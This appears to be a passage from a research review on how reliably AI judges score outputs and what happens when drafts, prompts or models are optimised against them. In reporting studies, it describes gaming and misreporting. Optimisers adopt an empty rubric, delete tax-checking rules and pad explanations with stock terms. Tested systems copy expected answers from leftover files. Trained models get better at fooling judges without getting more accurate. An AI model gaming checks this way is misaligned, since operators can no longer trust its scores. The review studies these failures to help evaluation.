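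A judge can give the same score to outputs that differ greatly in quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model convert pictures of tables into web code, which a program could check against a known answer. On two sets of tables, the judge tied 37.5% and 49.1% of pairs of different outputs, and 23.6% and 42.2% of pairs that clearly differed in accuracy. Kim tried several judges, both single and pairwise scoring, and three rules for breaking ties. Only one combination beat random selection on both sets, and its advantage depended on giving ties to the earliest output.

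More levels don't automatically help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale. A more promising fix is to use the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score. If it puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, the pipeline can record 8.4 instead of 8. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that this usually works better than taking the single stated score.

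Scoring each answer several times and averaging also breaks ties. In Landesberg's test on 500 prompts, the top score was tied 99% of the time when each answer was scored once and 29% of the time when five scores were averaged. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the newly broken ties did not lead to a better choice.

### Consistent bias

Averaging a judge's repeated scores reduces random error but does not remove bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this in essay marking, where each judge's scores were repeatable but erred in a direction particular to that judge. If a judge overrates a feature that varies between drafts, selection will favour drafts with more of it.

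Length is the most familiar example. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 answer pairs in seven languages. Judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. On overall quality, this gap was close to zero when the two answers had similar lengths, but 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. A search that produces unusually long drafts would therefore create the comparisons in which the judges were most biased.

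Evidence on length bias in newer judges conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, because people often prefer longer answers and a judge that agreed with them should show some correlation. Norman and colleagues tested only one set of judging instructions and warn against assuming that the bias has gone. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used eight more recent models to rank answers to doctors' questions. Each doubling in length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank, and the researchers had not finished checking the rankings with physicians.

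*Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguished padding from useful detail. It measured preference for longer answers on a scale where zero is neutral. When one answer was longer but no better, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and GPT-4o −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, which means it tended to prefer the shorter answer. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges in the test usually chose it. The bias has therefore shrunk or reversed in some models but not others, so an operator has to check the particular judge.

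A confident tone can have a similar effect. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave judges job-interview answers with the same technical content, worded either confidently or with hedges such as "I think". Llama 70B said none of the hedged answers showed clear understanding, but praised five of the confident ones for exceptional or deep knowledge. The numbers are small and the models are old, so this result doesn't show whether current judges behave the same way. Formatting can also mislead a scorer, as with the numbered but incorrect answer to the laundry problem.

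Position bias affects judges that see several texts at once. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's win rate differed from 50% when every pair appeared in both orders. The gap was 19.2 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer and larger models generally showed less bias, but GPT-5 slightly favoured the second position in tests by Mikhailov and colleagues.

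Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992, because it kept making the same mistake. Showing each pair in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie cancels a pure preference for one position, but it doubles the number of judge calls and can discard a lot of information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts from four older open-weight model families reversed when the order changed.

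### Shared error and self-preference

A second judge catches the first judge's mistakes only if it makes different ones. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Their five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with one another but 0.28 with people. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons.

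The judges were wrong about 38% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together less than 1% of the time. The benchmark had one annotator per comparison and a later review, so some of these shared "errors" may be the annotator's. In more than half of them, the annotator saw a tie and the judges picked a winner. Even so, agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it seems. This limits what an ensemble can do, and it means that scores from a held-out scorer may rise along with the original scores while quality falls.

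A related problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text like its own. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question, without being told which model wrote which. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Naming the model that wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, which suggests that the judges were responding to style or content rather than to the model's name.

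Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that this preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Those answers were also more predictable to the judges, with each token about twice as probable on average as in answers from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused it.

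Other studies suggest that not all judges favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two other judges had rated as about equal. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose its own answer 23 percentage points less often than a comparable answer by another model. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

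Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model often fails to recognise that its own answer is wrong simply because the question is too hard for it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge was just as easily fooled. With this comparison, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

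For the summarising service, errors the judge misses may matter more than its favouritism towards familiar writing. All eight drafts come from the same generator, so favouritism would raise all their scores and mostly affect whether they pass the gate, not how they rank. But if the generator misreads the source in a way the judge also accepts, neither selection nor the gate will remove the error.

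### Where judges do well

Judges are much better at comparing whole systems than at choosing individual texts, because random errors largely cancel over many prompts. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the same judge on the same answers, the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the system's overall score moved by about one point. A developer deciding which of two generators to use may be able to ignore that much noise, but a reader receives only one summary of each report, so an error in choosing it isn't averaged out.

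Even when comparing whole systems, a judge can get small differences wrong. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector work, found that its judge could reliably separate strong models from weak ones, but that the judge's random variation was about as large as typical gaps between neighbours in the ranking. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove self-preference. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family preference of 6.7 percentage points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of a popular leaderboard.

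Judges can also agree closely with the reference on individual texts, particularly when an answer is objectively right or wrong. On JudgeBench, a set of questions labelled for correctness, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, the best judge's kappa was only 0.511, though it matched people's choices 85% of the time when ties were excluded.

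Progress has been uneven in the same way. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed at about 0.45 on MT-Bench. A newer judge may therefore be better at noticing a wrong figure in a summary but not much better at deciding which findings readers need.

A judge with good agreement can also select well. On 300 prompts from another benchmark, RewardBench 2, Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 and a recovery of 86.7% when choosing among four answers. The operator still needs evidence that the judge selects well on the task at hand.

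### What to measure before optimising

The test should copy the pipeline. For the summarising service, the operator would take real reports, generate eight drafts of each with the actual generator, and have people assess every draft without seeing the judge's scores. The operator can then calculate the within-report correlation, the share of reports with a tie for first place, how often the judge picks the best draft, and how much of the attainable gain it recovers. The sample shouldn't include deliberately bad drafts, because they would make the judge look better than it is. In Landesberg's main dataset, recovering half the gain from four answers would take a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, but the threshold will differ for other tasks.

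Estimating recovery takes more reports than an operator might expect. Using reference scores for about 500 prompts, Landesberg estimated recovery at 23.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3% to 29.1%. With 50 prompts, the margin of error would be roughly three times as wide, at nearly 20 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to tell a very good judge from a useless one, but not to choose between two similar judges.

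The same assessments can reveal bias. If the judge's winners are consistently longer, more confident or more heavily formatted than the drafts people chose, a larger search will probably exaggerate the difference. Norman and colleagues also recommend scoring the same texts at least three times, swapping the order of every pair, and reporting kappa rather than the raw percentage of matches. They advise testing on both preference and correctness tasks because Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench.

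People should make the reference assessments wherever possible, because a stronger judge may share the first one's errors. If the service revises drafts using the judge's comments, the sample also has to include revised drafts, since revision can produce summaries the generator would rarely write by itself.

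## What happens when a draft is revised and rescored many times?

Best-of-n compares drafts that the generator writes independently, so a bad draft doesn't affect the others. In a refinement loop, each revision starts from the version before it, so if the loop keeps a bad revision, every later round builds on it.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a report finds that a drug reduced symptoms in patients under 50, and the third revision of its summary drops the age limit to shorten a sentence. The fourth revision starts from text that implies the drug works at any age. Unless the generator or the judge checks that sentence against the report again, the error stays, and a later revision may move it to the opening line.

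Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of accumulation without a judge. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields and asked for an edit followed by its reverse. For example, a model might split an accounts ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original document, so a program could score the damage by comparing the final version with the original. Each model made ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

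| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These were the three best results, on a scale where 100 means no damage. Newer models may do better, and the edits were more demanding than polishing a summary. But the study found that a short test can miss the problem. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but ended at 48.3 and 64.1.

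### When a loop gains

A judge can stop some of this damage. Suppose it compares each revision with the current version, and the loop keeps the revision only if the judge accepts it. Some revisions improve the text, some damage it, and the rest make no real difference. The average change in quality per round is then

$$p_{\text{up}}\, a_{\text{up}}\, s_{\text{up}} - p_{\text{down}}\, a_{\text{down}}\, s_{\text{down}}$$

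Repeated revision improves the text on average only if the product of three quantities is larger for revisions that improve it than for revisions that damage it. The quantities are the chance that a revision is of that kind (p), the chance that the judge accepts such a revision (a), and the average size of the change (s).

In an invented example, 20% of revisions add 0.05 to a summary's quality, 30% remove 0.07, and the other half make no difference. The outcome depends on the judge:

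| Judge | Improvements accepted | Damage accepted | Change per round | Change over eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, every revision kept | 100% | 100% | −0.0110 | −0.088 |
| Moderate | 70% | 50% | −0.0035 | −0.028 |
| Better at spotting damage | 70% | 30% | +0.0007 | +0.006 |
| Strict about everything | 20% | 20% | −0.0022 | −0.018 |

The moderate judge prevents about two-thirds of the loss, but quality still falls. Rejecting more revisions of every kind only slows the decline. To keep quality from falling here, a judge must be at least 2.1 times as likely to accept a revision that improves the draft as one that damages it, and the moderate judge is only 1.4 times as likely.

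If the judge accepts a revision only when it scores higher, the score never falls, so the operator would see no sign of trouble in it. Yet among the changes the moderate judge accepts that affect quality, slightly more than half make the summary worse.

Outcomes also vary widely around the average. With the moderate judge, if the rounds are independent, about 35% of summaries are better after eight rounds, 6% are unchanged and 59% are worse.

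### Why good drafts are at greater risk

The example uses the same odds for every draft, but a good draft has fewer faults to fix and more good material to spoil. Suppose the loop starts from a better summary, so that only 10% of revisions help and each of those adds 0.03. Even with the judge that is better at spotting damage, quality now falls by about 0.004 a round on average.

This effect is easiest to measure on questions with known answers, where revision can only fix a wrong answer or break a right one. If A is the share of answers that are correct before revision, the change in accuracy is

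$$(1 - A) \times \text{fix rate} - A \times \text{break rate}$$

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared the answers of 29 open-weight models before and after one round of revision without outside feedback. Two of the results show how much the starting point matters:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
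| Wrong answers fixed | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers broken | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates the break-even point for revision. At 75% accuracy, the share of wrong answers fixed must be more than three times the share of right answers broken. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as high, so a loop that breaks over 5.3% of right answers can't improve accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

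Reitich illustrates this with an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly. After the model reviewed its own answers, only 183 were correct. When the researchers used an answer key to have the model revise only its wrong answers, 195 were correct.

If the fix and break rates stay constant, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes, repeated revision pulls accuracy towards a fixed limit:

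$$\frac{\text{fix rate}}{\text{fix rate} + \text{break rate}}$$

With a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 5%, the limit is about 86%. A generator that starts at 75% climbs towards it, and one that starts at 95% falls towards it. In both cases, nearly three-quarters of the gap closes within three rounds.

The errors that remain in good work may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of reflection. DeepSeek, the stronger model, corrected 20% in the first round and few after that. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper suggests that stronger models' remaining errors more often come from setting up the problem incorrectly, which rereading rarely corrects.

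Revising a draft that has nothing wrong with it can damage it but not improve it. Reitich had a small Llama model revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and the model broke 28 of them. When Reitich also supplied material from a second model, it broke 100. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study of six kinds of task in which AI agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty. A judge that has to comment on every draft could cause the same problem by finding fault with a good one.

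### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues' 2024 college-essay experiment was an early demonstration of over-optimisation in a refinement loop. It started with 23 human-written essays. The judge and the human raters used the same rubric, with marks from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall mark. Three people rated each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay.

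The experiment used the same model as both an online and an offline judge. The online judge took part in the loop and had access to earlier drafts. The offline judge received one essay at a time, as the human raters did, and had no influence on the revisions.

GPT-3.5 was both generator and judge. The online judge, which took part in the revision loop, gave the original essays scores similar to those from human raters, but it scored the revised essays much higher than people did. The offline judge, which was the same model given each essay in isolation, stayed close to the human scores. This suggests that taking part in the loop inflated the online judge's scores.

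The online judge and the human raters agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. On the rest of the rubric, human ratings levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds.

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the generator and the judge were each given one or three earlier rounds as context. When both had the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

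The amount of history alone can't explain the size of the gap. When the generator and judge saw different amounts of history, one of them saw more than in the setting where both saw one round, yet the gap was smaller. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model that share a conversation come to misread the rubric in the same way. But each setting had only 23 essays, so there may have been a gap even where none was statistically significant.

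When GPT-4 both revised and scored the drafts, its scores were still too high, but human ratings rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Much newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

Earlier drafts can also mislead the generator. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, one of the worst-affected models in the study, gradually became less accurate as it refined its previous attempts, while a majority vote among its independent answers became steadily more accurate.

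Clearing the conversation history does not reliably produce better revisions. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and an exact list of its faults. This changed how often models stopped repeating an earlier draft, but did not reliably increase the number of tasks they completed.

### The table-recognition experiment

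Kim's evidence on tied scores, in the previous section, came from a refinement loop. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote web code to reproduce a table from an image, judged the result, listed its errors and wrote a new version. It repeated this until there were eight versions of each table, and each version replaced the last regardless of its score. Kim measured the accuracy of every version from 0 to 1 against a known answer that the model never saw.

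| | Financial tables | Tables from mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tables | 476 | 272 |
| Average change, first to eighth version | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Tables that improved | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Tables that got worse | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Tables that lost more than 0.10 | 11.8% | 4.4% |

On the financial tables, the average fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and almost half of the drop came with the first revision. On the mixed documents, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so there was no significant net change.

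The loop produced some better versions. Using the known answer to choose the best of the eight would have raised the average on the financial tables by 0.019. But the versions the judge scored highest were worse on average than the first versions.

Kim also simulated a rule that accepted a revision only if it beat the current version by a set number of points. On the financial tables, no margin did better than keeping the first version, and the widest margins avoided losses only because no revision met them. On the mixed documents, a 20-point margin recovered 44.5% of the attainable gain, though Kim chose that margin after seeing the results.

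Bad advice from the judge seemed a likely cause. In one case, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell, which matched the known answer. The judge marked this as an error that obscured the table's hierarchy, and the generator then turned the label into a full-width heading.

To test this explanation, Kim repeated the loop without the judge's comments, leaving only a general instruction to improve the table. On the 99 financial tables that both loops completed, open-ended rewriting did as much damage as rewriting with comments, with an average loss of 0.012 in each case, although the comments made the generator change its output more often.

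Kim also compared the general instruction with a narrower one on all the financial tables, again without comments. The narrower instruction told the generator to keep the table's structure unless the picture clearly showed a mistake. Under it, 0.8% of tables lost more than 0.10, compared with 3.6% under the general instruction, but average quality did not improve.

The average loss is less certain than the severe failures, because it almost disappeared in later runs without the judge's comments, while some tables still broke badly. Some of the measured damage came from differing conventions, since a reader might find a full-width heading usable. No human readers assessed the tables.

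Kim also tried five other generators on 100 tables each. Those that started out weakest tended to benefit most. One with a lot of room for improvement gained about 0.09, while one that started with high accuracy lost about 0.06. This fits the arithmetic for good drafts, but so few generators provide only weak evidence.

### Loops that helped

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a Llama model criticises an answer, rewrites it, and compares the new version with the old one. The loop keeps the new version only if the model prefers it, and stops at the first rejection or after ten rounds.

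Cayir and colleagues compared Refine-n-Judge with a loop that kept every revision. After one or two rounds, GPT-4, acting as an outside judge, showed almost no preference between their outputs. With more rounds, it preferred those from Refine-n-Judge up to 72.5% of the time.

The judge inside the loop was much more reliable early on. When Cayir and colleagues repeated its comparisons with the answers in random order, it always chose the first revision over the original. Its consistency fell to 80% within four revisions and was close to 50%, or chance, for the last decision, between the final version and the one it had rejected.

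Stopping at the first rejection limits the harm an unreliable judge can do. If the judge has a 50% chance of accepting each revision, regardless of quality, a loop that stops at the first rejection keeps at most one more revision on average, however many rounds remain. A loop that continues after rejections keeps an average of four over the next eight rounds.

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4's judgements, so it can't rule out over-optimisation. GPT-4 chose the refined answer over the best of ten ordinary ones 98.4% of the time, which could reflect style as much as quality. The gain was smaller in a test on acronyms, which have checkable answers: 81.2% were correct after refinement, compared with 74.8% for a single attempt.

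In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran loops of 12 turns with no judge deciding what to keep. Four models worked on 50 problems each in programming, mathematics and scientific ideas. On each turn after the first, the model received only its previous answer and an instruction, which was either vague, such as "improve it", or specific.

Programs usually got worse with repeated revision. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on up to 90% of problems on the first turn, but the pass rates of the better models often fell to near zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew more than 40-fold. The design probably exaggerated the decline, because the model could no longer see the original problem.

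In mathematics, accuracy rose over the 12 turns, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for more detail on each step worked best and brought Llama to 82%, while asking for a different method often left accuracy below 20%. The 82% figure deserves some caution because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, the problems were very difficult, and a Gemini model marked the answers.

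*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also found a benefit on reasoning problems. Its loop kept correcting wrong answers over successive rounds and made few correct answers wrong. A separate criticism step helped in most settings.

Repeated revision can also reach a stable text without a judge. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 polish 50 research abstracts ten times each, with instructions to preserve every claim and number. At temperature 0, every abstract stopped changing, after 2.6 rounds on average. A Gemini judge compared versions of ten abstracts and preferred the final one every time, with no change in meaning. No human readers checked the results, so the experiment is better evidence of stability than of quality.

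### Why some loops help and others do harm

The wording of the instruction affects how often revision does damage. Zhang used five wordings to ask 11 models to reconsider the same answers to reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Pushing a model harder to change its answer spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. Kim's instruction to preserve the table's structure and the abstract-polishing instruction both restricted what the model could change. Such restrictions limit the damage but can also prevent improvements.

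Knowing which drafts need work also helps. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models whether each of their multiple-choice answers was right, without revealing the correct answer. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when the models reviewed their answers unaided. Most models still fixed fewer of their wrong answers than they would have by guessing randomly among the other options, so much of the benefit probably came from leaving right answers alone.

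Feedback is most useful when it is exact and the model can act on it. Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models on writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count or required words. After each draft, a program listed all remaining faults, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the failed loops returned to an earlier draft word for word. But the best models had near-perfect results, which suggests that when one of them revises badly, the cause is more likely to be unreliable feedback than an inability to follow feedback.

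The studies also measured quality in different ways, which affects the comparison. Pan and colleagues used human ratings and Kim used known answers, while much of the evidence for Refine-n-Judge and for polishing abstracts comes from other judges. Some of those gains could therefore be over-optimisation that those judges also missed. The improvements in mathematics are stronger evidence because the problems had known answers, but they came from tasks where many first attempts were wrong.

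The summarising service has several features that make revision risky. It starts with the best of eight drafts, so there is less to fix, and that draft's score is probably already too high. The judge's comments are open-ended, and no program can check whether a summary covers the findings that matter. The service also replaces the draft every round and keeps retrying until one passes, which adds further risk when nobody reads the result.

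## What happens when prompts or models are tuned to a judge?

When the summarising service uses the judge's scores to rewrite the generator's standing prompt or train its weights, any mistake in those scores carries over to every later summary. This tuning can also make best-of-n less useful. Suppose a new line in the prompt tells the generator to open with a confident statement of the main finding, and the judge rewards this even when the report is tentative. All eight drafts for every report now open confidently, leaving no cautious draft to select. The gate is unlikely to stop them, since the operator kept the new line for raising scores.

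Over-optimisation against a judge is harder to undo in a trained model than in a prompt, because reverting to an earlier version of the model also discards anything useful it has learned since.

### Failures in a working prompt optimiser

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automatic prompt optimisers on contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. A model rewrote a prompt, and the system reran its test cases and kept the new prompt if the pass rate did not fall. The paper is good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often, because it is a single practitioner's field report based on one family of models and ten test sets of 9 to 100 cases, with one run per result.

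In an early prototype, the optimiser was tuning the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote free-form text with no ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a default rating of 3. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the system adopted the empty rubric, and only a human audit revealed the problem.

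For example, suppose three programs deserve scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.33 points, whereas rating every program 3 gives an average error of 0.67. But the lenient judge still ranks the best program first, which a constant rating can't do because it gives every program the same score.

A wrong label caused a different failure. A data-loading fault had marked some contracts as compliant even though human reviewers had found violations. One of these contracts lacked required tax clauses, and the system under test correctly pointed this out. The label made this correct answer count as a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In a one-off evaluation, the label would have produced one wrong mark, but here the system lost its instructions for checking tax clauses in every later contract.

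The optimiser could also find a weakness in a judge without faulty data pointing to it. One judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers and favoured certain stock terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation included a preamble full of those terms. This is the prompt, mentioned earlier, that raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision.

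In some early runs, the systems under test could read files left over from previous evaluations. They copied the expected answers from these files and passed all 47 cases in a contract test. Without access to files or tools, the same setup passed 68.1%. A faulty test case exposed the cheating. It required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no genuine analysis would do.

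Tuning a judge on a small sample also gave misleading results. On 15 folders of code rated by senior engineers, the tuned judge matched the engineers' ratings exactly 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it matched the reference ratings only 51.9% of the time. If the full set includes those 15 and the judge rated them the same way, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the reference ratings for those 39 came from another model, not engineers.

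Wahi also tried four changes to the judge's scoring instructions, and none raised agreement on the 54 folders above the original 46.3%. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the rating instead of after raised agreement to 51.9%. That is only three more folders than at the start, and every round used the same 54, so the gain could be partly luck. Wahi eventually let fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge.

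### Why reusing test cases is misleading

Reusing the same test cases each round can produce a false improvement even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose a service tests 50 prompt changes on the same reports, and none of the changes makes a real difference. The score still moves by chance with each change, with a standard deviation of one point.

If the service writes 50 complete prompts in advance and tests them all, the best will appear about 2.2 points better than the original. If it instead tries the 50 changes one after another and keeps each one that raises the score, half will appear to help. The average apparent gain per change is about 0.4 points, counting rejected changes as zero. If the effects add up, the final prompt will appear 20 points better.

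Both methods take 50 measurements and have a true gain of zero. The fixed list's result includes one prompt's good luck, while the step-by-step search's result includes the good luck from every change the service kept.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, explain how large the difference can be. To measure m fixed candidates with a margin of error τ, the number of test cases has to grow only in proportion to

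$$\frac{\log m}{\tau^2}$$

Going from 10 fixed candidates to 1,000 takes about three times as many cases. If each new candidate depends on earlier results and the analyst averages scores over the same cases, the number of cases needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, so the same increase would take 100 times as many. This is a worst case, and an ordinary prompt optimiser may need fewer.

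*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, a follow-up by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), describes an experiment on generated data with 10,000 variables and a random label. Because the label was random, no method could predict it more than 50% of the time. The researchers split the data into a training set and a test set of 10,000 examples each. They kept variables that seemed to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored over 63% on the test set but no better than chance on new data. The researchers had used the test set to choose the variables, so it was no longer an independent check.

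Prompt optimisers can also overfit to the examples they receive as feedback. In a diagnostic experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. *TextReg* (2026) describes how, as optimisation continues, an overfitted prompt may grow longer, collect rules for particular cases, and work less well on unfamiliar inputs.

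Some gains carry over to new cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned a prompt on 24 research tasks and tested it on 500 others about different topics. The average score on the 500 rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a clear gain, though smaller than on the original 24. On Wahi's largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases available for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back, which is encouraging but represents only two cases.

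Testing a prompt on new cases shows whether it has overfitted to the old ones, but may not show whether it exploits the judge. The preamble of stock terms would probably have raised the same judge's scores on new contracts too. The research-agent study used the same scoring method for tuning and testing, so it is better evidence against memorisation of the tasks than against exploitation of the judge.

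*PromptOps* (2026) found that retuning a judge's prompt after its inputs changed restored some of its lost performance, but usually not all. Each retuning can also make the judge more specialised to the cases it has just seen.

### Training on verdicts without an answer key

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. In each round, a small Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

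After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems. The judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%. When the reward was based on correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. This suggests that rewarding the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method itself, caused the pass rate to rise without a gain in accuracy.

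The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly set out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. Using a larger judge or requiring a unanimous vote reduced the number accepted but did not solve the problem.

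Training against the unanimous vote did not solve the problem either. The three judges unanimously accepted 73% of wrong answers afterwards, up from 41%. The 14B judge, which Zhou had kept out of the training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Accuracy was flat, but an operator using the 14B judge as a held-out scorer would have seen only rising scores.

Changing the judge's procedure worked far better. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though the generator's answer was visible throughout. The judge could solve the problems, but the answer it was shown had biased its verdicts.

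Zhou then repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer and accepted only answers that exactly matched its own. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy still did not improve much.

Having the judge write its own solution first also depends on the judge being able to do the task. On programming problems, this step made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Summaries are a further difficulty because a good summary has no single correct wording to match. A judge could list a report's main findings before reading the summary, but Zhou leaves open-ended tasks like this to future work.

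The size of the failure depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If A is the share of correct answers, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy is

$$(1-A) \times \text{share of wrong answers accepted} - A \times \text{share of right answers rejected}$$

The gap can't exceed 1 − A, where A is accuracy, so it can reach 80 percentage points at 20% accuracy but only 5 at 95%. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. A model of the same size that reasoned normally was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points.

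Chance can also affect whether the failure appears. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's scores became inflated in three of five runs. One training run without the problem is therefore little reason to assume that the next will be safe.

### A judge that had the answer key

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case in which a judge was fooled despite having the correct answer, which should make a judge much harder to fool. Su trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, a Qwen3 4B model learned only from general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o compared each of its answers to the correct one.

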